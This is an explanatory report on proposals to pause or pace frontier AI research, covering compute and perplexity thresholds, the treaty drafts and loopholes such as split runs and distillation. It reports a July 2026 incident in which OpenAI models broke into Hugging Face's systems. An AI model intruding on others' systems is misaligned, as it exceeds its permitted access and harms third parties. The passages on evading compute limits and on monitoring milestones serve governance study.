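# Pausing or pacing frontier AI research: feasibility and the definition of capability

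## What a pause or a slowdown would restrict

A pause on frontier AI research would temporarily stop developers from making the most capable AI models more capable. Pacing would slow or time the arrival of models above a stated level of capability, without stopping all progress. Both concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. Both also need a limit that developers may not cross, but there is no agreed measure of capability on which to set one.

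Until the summer of 2026, calls for a slowdown came mostly from academics and critics of the industry. Axios (2026) reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, told reporters in July about talks with White House officials on the "need to pace it as the models get more capable".

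### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training means adjusting its numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs improve. Leading companies publish little about how they do this, but there is a fully documented case slightly behind the frontier. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released the data, code and logs for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

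Staff start by collecting text, removing duplicates and harmful material, and balancing the topics. The K2 Team also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or part of one).

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the compute, the arithmetic that the chips perform. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The K2 Team trained its large model on 15.1 trillion tokens this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Mistakes at that scale are expensive, so the K2 Team used small experiments to make its main choices beforehand. The team then continued the same kind of training on 1.9 trillion tokens of better-chosen text, longer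 documents and records of AI agents at work, a stage it calls mid-training.

Post-training then shapes what the model does with what it has learned. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training favours whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its large model, for jobs such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one within minutes, and then trained the merged model on worked demonstrations. This post-training took 13.3 days in all. Post-training generally needs moderate compute and a lot of labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule that halted only pretraining would therefore still let developers improve the base models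 they already have.

Companies often use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used this way, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis with later updates. This matters for a pause or slowdown because part of that internal use is building the next model. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

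Releasing a model means giving outsiders access to it, either through the company's servers or, for open-weight models, by letting anyone download the parameters. Developers surround the model with search tools, filters and other software. They also keep fine-tuning it after release, without repeating pretraining, so a product already on sale can gain new abilities.

A ban on "training" has to specify whether it covers experiments, because most spending on research compute goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed research spending in stock-market filings.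 The rest of the spending went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies and measure dollars, which don't correspond exactly to computing operations.

Research also competes with customers for computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or running trained models. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

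Better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of compute. One of the smaller K2 models nearly matches a related model that the team trained on the same data, while using one-seventh as many parameters per token. These gains, known as algorithmic efficiency, come from researchers' ideas and the experiments that test them. A limit on the size of the largest training run would not stop either.

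### Five things people call a pause

The word "pause" covers at least five different rules, and they restrict different parts of this process.

The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would stop all frontier training. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave idle whatever those customers did not use. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data before the stop began and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A company can also stop training on its own. Altman said OpenAI had to pause training after a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

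A ban on release keeps a model from customers but lets the laboratory keep working. The United States came close to this in mid-2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped for several weeks under export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Such measures do not restrict models that a company never meant to sell. One of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype.

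Other proposals set a ceiling on capability but let developers go as fast as they like below it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which roughly means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Its signatories want the ban to stay until there is strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

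A limit on speed delays every level of capability without prohibiting any. OpenAI once suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The AI Futures Project would instead regulate how companies divide their compute. They might have to devote at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because companies must publish the safety research, auditors would not have to distinguish it from capability research, which the group expects regulators to find very hard. A company that used the published share to improve its models would bear the full expense of research that its competitors could also use. Some of the safety research would still advance capabilities, and the group's projections count the safety share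 as equivalent to another 5% for capability research. The group also suggests slowing progress through a waiting period before companies may use a new model in AI research.

Finally, a conditional stop restricts nothing until a trigger is met. In its safety policy, OpenAI has pledged to halt development if a model reaches the risk tier it calls "critical", until the company can build better controls. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) proposed in August 2026 that a national policy take this form. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold can accept such a rule because they don't expect it to take effect, and IFP counts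 on this to bring different camps together. The difficulty is then judging whether the trigger has been met. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought that the Hugging Face incident might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" line, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Real proposals mix these types. The best-known one combined a stop to training with a ceiling and an end date.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

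The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Other AI development could continue.

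The letter gave no way to measure a model's power. It also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. Nine days after the letter, the institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It did not specify the threshold. Elsewhere in the FAQs, it described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4".

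Within nine days, then, there were three candidate limits: models more powerful than GPT-4, models trained with more compute, and larger models. These limits can restrict different models. The largest K2 model is smaller than most of the four rival open-weight models that the K2 Team compared it with, yet it comes first or second on most tests of coding and agent work. It falls behind on expert-level science, so its rank by power depends on the test. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so a competitor planning a training run in April 2023 could not have known whether it would exceed a limit based on either.

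The letter and the FAQ also seem to treat post-training differently. If OpenAI had stopped all new pretraining and spent the six months on reinforcement learning for GPT-4 itself, the result might well have been more powerful than GPT-4 without being larger. Such training appears to breach the letter's wording but not the FAQ's.

The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had failed to secure a pause, and that its organiser, Max Tegmark, had never expected it to stop the companies. Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. The limit's vagueness did not decide the outcome, since nobody tried to apply it.

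### The July 2026 statement

Employees of the leading developers published the next prominent appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. It starts from the premise that those developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capability might grow faster than people can understand or control it, and society "may need the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

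The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some wanted more than the shared statement asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

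The signatories were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever warned in a comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533 and OpenAI for 330, together about three quarters of the total, while Google had 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement officially. The count passed 1,200 the next day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 in early August, and by September there were 1,386.

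The statement has far more support than the 2023 letter among the people whose work it concerns, but much less content. It sets no duration or limit and does not define "pace." About a week later, the AI Futures Project defined pacing as "moderating the time" at which developers in one or more countries build AI above a stated level of capability. A rule based on this definition would still need to specify the capability level, the timing and the countries covered. The group lists many things the rule could act on, including measured capability, the supply of compute and how it is divided between uses, risk assessments, public releases and human researchers.

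IFP calls the term "pacing" vague, and people who favour it can disagree about how fast models should improve. Under IFP's version, "paced" automated AI research might still improve models much faster than they improve today. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants companies to be ready to give up nearly all their capability research for a time.

### The argument in five premises

Someone who holds that a pause or a pacing rule is feasible, in the full sense that it would work and be worth having, is committed to five premises:

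1. *Rule-makers can draw a limit that tracks the danger.* Work beyond the line is dangerous, work short of it is acceptably safe, and developers can tell in advance which side a project will fall on.
2. *Blocked effort does not reach the same danger by another route.* The money, staff and compute that leave restricted research do not produce the same abilities through work that the rule permits.
3. *Those able to cross the limit accept it.* This applies to companies and to governments, whether they agree freely or under pressure.
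4. *Someone sees a breach in time to respond.* The interval between the first detectable sign of cheating and a dangerous model is long enough for others to act.
5. *The delay is worth its cost.* What people do with the added time outweighs the benefits they postpone and any new risks that the pause creates.

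## Capability measured by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and laws state it in powers of ten, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The European Union and California use training compute to decide which models their AI laws cover, and one draft treaty uses it to define which training runs it would ban.

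These rules use compute only as a stand-in for capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy".

### Why regulators started with compute

A rule against making dangerous models has to apply before the models exist and can be tested. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they chose compute because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use because they have to allocate chips to a large run in advance. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins.

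Compute also depends on scarce physical resources. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and which are hard to take back. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A government can find such a site and can keep chips from a particular buyer.

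Compute is relevant to capability because general performance has improved predictably as developers have used more of it. But Sastry and colleagues also noted that a narrow model can be dangerous with little compute, for example in military use, and that better algorithms reduce the compute that any given ability requires.

### How to count it

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

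C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, training compute is C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

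The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware, made by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 15 days.

The short formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and many recent models don't. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of about 23.

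The Commission asks for a figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. That error hardly matters if crossing a threshold only means extra paperwork, but a ban would need a buffer to allow for it.

### The thresholds in force and in draft

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, under which a model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then document it and have a copyright policy. The higher one is in the AI Act itself, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold,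 and must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The European Commission can depart from the 10^25 FLOP threshold in both directions. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model below it as equally risky. A chess program that took 10^24 FLOP to train would not count as general-purpose. The European test therefore already combines compute with a judgement about what the model can do.

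California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. State officials must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed direct requirements on how companies operate, but Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

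Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap it at one-hundredth of California's threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | The example model (6.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^22 | Declaration, inspection and approval | Above |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Documentation and copyright duties | Above |
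| Draft treaty | 10^24 | Prohibition | Above, by a factor of 6.3 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification and risk management | Below, at 63% |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting | Below, at 6% |

A company could therefore sell the example model in Europe without systemic-risk duties, but the treaty would have forbidden the company to train it. To comply with the treaty, the company would have to stop training a 70-billion-parameter model after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

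### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Their draft, published in November 2025, has 15 articles and describes a halt that could last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would manage the system from day to day. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, data and a compute estimate, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could halt one that produced worrying abilities.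 Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

For models that already exist, the treaty bans any further training run above 10^23 FLOP. It does not withdraw the models themselves, because between 50 and 100 had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these were open-weight.

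The drafters set the ceiling slightly below the training compute of the best open-weight models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. The drafters call their numbers best guesses. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

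A cap on compute would not stop capability from rising through better algorithms, so the treaty restricts research as well. It covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

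The technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish anything in the prohibited class. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

The drafters accept that governments are not yet willing to do this, and they sketch six stages as one possible path. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would begin tracking chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would not negotiate the ban and test ways to verify compliance until the third stage. The full treaty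 would take effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for putting the solutions into practice.

The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Members could respond to a serious violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

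The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence by much. That assumption has become weaker, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026. According to the draft, once AI can substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. If governments adopted the text today, they would probably need to control use from the start.

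### How many models would cross each line

A compute threshold that covers a handful of models in one year can cover hundreds a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected these counts from trends in investment, chip prices and the length of training runs. The first model Epoch AI knew of above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. More than 100 models would have passed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, and the first would pass 10^28 in 2028.

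These figures are very uncertain. The number of models exceeding 10^26 by 2030 would be 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counted only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, and Epoch AI considered fewer than half of them notable. It also counted a base model and all its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry, although R1 is a reasoning model with abilities that V3 lacked.

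As more models exceed the compute threshold, regulators enforcing a disclosure law need more staff or a higher threshold. Under a pause, however, raising the threshold as the industry grows would permit the models the pause was meant to stop.

### What the count has to include

The formula describes one developer training one model once. Real development is messier, and the existing rules handle the complications differently.

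Suppose someone spends another 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for the finished 70-billion-parameter model. California would add this to the original total, making 7.3 × 10^24, because its threshold covers the first run and any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU would do the same if the original developer did the extra training. Another company doing that training would take on a developer's duties only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which here is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty would ban the extra training if the model predated the treaty, because 10^24 FLOP is ten times the limit for such runs.

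The European one-third rule looks too generous for a pause. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models using far less than a third of the original compute. California's vetoed bill set a fixed figure instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered models above 10^26 FLOP and treated a fine-tuned version of one as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For the smallest covered models, that is also just under a third. Counting all training compute together is better but still not enough. The extra training in the example raises the total by only 16%, while the gain in ability might be much greater. A pause would need a running total and, as in the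 treaty, a separate and much lower limit on post-training.

Synthetic data raises a different problem, because the developer uses compute to generate the training text before training begins. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model's parameters don't need adjusting. If another 70-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion of the example's 15 trillion tokens, that would add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers often discard most of the text they generate, and the European Commission counts the discarded text too. If this developer kept one token in ten, the total for generation and training would rise to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the systemic-risk threshold, even though the model's size and the amount of training text would be the same.

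The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public text. A developer could apparently get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The treaty defines training as adjusting a model's parameters, so it does not count compute used to generate text. Its inspectors would instead have to rely on their access to the data and on the list of approved techniques.

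Ruiloba Portilla, who tested the treaty's thresholds, found this route harder to dismiss than the more familiar worry that models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. A model could work at length on hard problems, its developer could train a successor of similar size on the best solutions, and the successor could then do the same. The data contain no direct evidence that companies do this, but generating good solutions is getting much cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. A compute limit that ignores data generation would not cover this process. For a pause, the count should include the compute behind all synthetic data a developer makes, whether or not it is published.

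In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's text takes about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP teacher. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. If it counted that compute, every small phone model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model.

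That omission is tolerable when the teacher is already on the market, since a student is usually weaker than its teacher and so mainly spreads existing abilities. It is serious when the teacher exceeded the limit, because a company could train a prohibited model in secret, distil it and declare only the student. Inspectors would therefore need to know which models produced the student's training text, and a rule should also prohibit students of prohibited models.

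A developer can also split one run into several. The treaty's limits apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A company could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then do ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be legal, and the total would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The runs can also happen in parallel, as when the K2 Team trained specialist versions and then merged them.

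The European rules deal with both tricks. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model, and it adds in the training behind any weights that the developer merges or reuses. The treaty could adopt this method. As drafted, it depends on inspectors to notice that several declared runs belong together, and they would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP. A hundred runs of about that size would add up to a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would keep chips in monitored sites, except in clusters no larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but many clusters working together could be much faster, so the treaty also seeks to stop research on that kind of training.

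Even a complete count of each model's training compute would miss much of the research, since final training runs use only a minority of research compute. The European Commission excludes experiments that help only through what people learn from them. This makes sense for classifying a product, but a pause with the same exclusion would leave much of the research uncovered.

### A rough measure that inspectors can check

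*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute limits while conceding that compute is a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. It argues that the obvious alternative, testing for dangerous abilities, can find only the dangers that the testers thought of. Two governments can agree on an amount of compute, and that number is available early enough to prevent a training run. Scher and colleagues compare a compute limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" tests would.

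Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and inspectors can compare it with chips and running time. For rivals who distrust each other, a limit based on it is more useful than a better definition of capability that neither side can verify. This is a good reason not to delay a limit until a more precise measure exists. Training compute also still tracks capability to some extent. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher than others with the same amount of computation at answer time, and concluded that training compute thresholds remain viable.

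The reply is weaker on how to keep the limit in the right place. Because algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year, so someone has to keep lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give this job to an expert panel, which would adjust the limit when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This still relies on capability tests, but they would only have to show that efficiency had improved, which is easier than detecting every danger. The panel would still learn of an improvement only after someone had trained the model that revealed it. The limit therefore has to be low enough to allow for at least one unexpected improvement, and a lower limit prohibits a larger number of harmless models.

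## Capability measured by prediction error

A compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. A limit on how well a model predicts text would avoid this problem, because a better pretraining method lowers the model's error without extra compute, and a developer who found one would reach the limit sooner.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, after which the next limit would apply. One possible milestone, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought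 monitoring, the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed with a company post that also put monitoring first. They did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

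### How the score works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for each token in the test text, takes −ln p each time and averages the results. For a text of N tokens, that average is the loss:

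loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A token with a predicted probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, since −ln 1 = 0, while a token with a predicted probability of 5% adds about 3. If a text has three tokens with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. This means the model's uncertainty about each token was roughly equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely options.

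OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7. Each number determines the other, so people often use the two words interchangeably. OpenAI's chart labels the loss "log-perplexity".

Pachocki connects this score to intelligence through compression. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs about log₂(1/p) bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make a smaller file. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would reduce the average from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token and make the file 23% smaller. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a very good compressor, and most other methods in AI as ways of "harnessing" the resulting intelligence.

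### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The series it published covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick list the levels that Pachocki singled out:

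| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
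| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet identified |

Pachocki feels urgency mainly because of the mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks that something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would struggle to keep up.

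Pachocki matched abilities to losses only after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted where each ability would fall on the chart. Pachocki does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects it may be something nobody tests for today. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, they would be guessing that everything short of it is safe. They would have better grounds for setting it at the lowest loss of any model that outsiders have already studied closely.

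Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A drop of the same size may matter more near that floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits on loss might therefore allow much larger steps in capability later on.

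The loss has also fallen at very uneven speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

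Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the change at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Two capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks, show no matching acceleration. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

Some of the acceleration may come from OpenAI catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but considers it possible because OpenAI admits that its test sample is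 small.

Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Someone who had paced OpenAI by its models' prediction error would have seen very little progress in the years reasoning models arrived, and then a sudden jump that broader measures of capability don't show.

### Making scores comparable

A common limit has to mean the same thing at every company. Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming the proposal and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. But Anthropic had measured the curve on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that people can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the loss values.

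One reason the numbers differ is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that two equally capable models can get very different losses because their vocabularies differ. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte test file into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another's cuts it into 300 tokens, with an average loss of 0.75. Both models have a total loss of 225, so they predicted the file equally well, but a rule that stops models with an average loss below 0.80 would stop only the second.

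A per-byte score fixes this. The tester divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer, and both models score 0.225. The problem may also affect comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series might not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the series would understate how much GPT-4o had improved.

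Dividing by bytes does not make scores comparable if companies test on different texts. Some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict, and a model from another company might do badly on OpenAI's sample just because it wasn't trained on OpenAI's in-house libraries. Companies would need to use the same test set, and it would have to stay hidden, because a developer with a copy could train on it. An outside body could hold the text and run the test. It would need access to the base model (the version before post-training), which customers normally don't get. It would also have to replace the text from time to time in case it leaked.

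A test on open-weight models suggests that this could work. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used a loss that does not depend on the tokenizer and text written after every model's training cutoff, drawn from nine datasets in three groups: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The models' scores on the three groups correlated strongly. This partly answers another worry about OpenAI's chart, that recent models may predict code better only because developers now train them on more of it. Scores on individual datasets did not always agree as closely, so a shared test should mix several.

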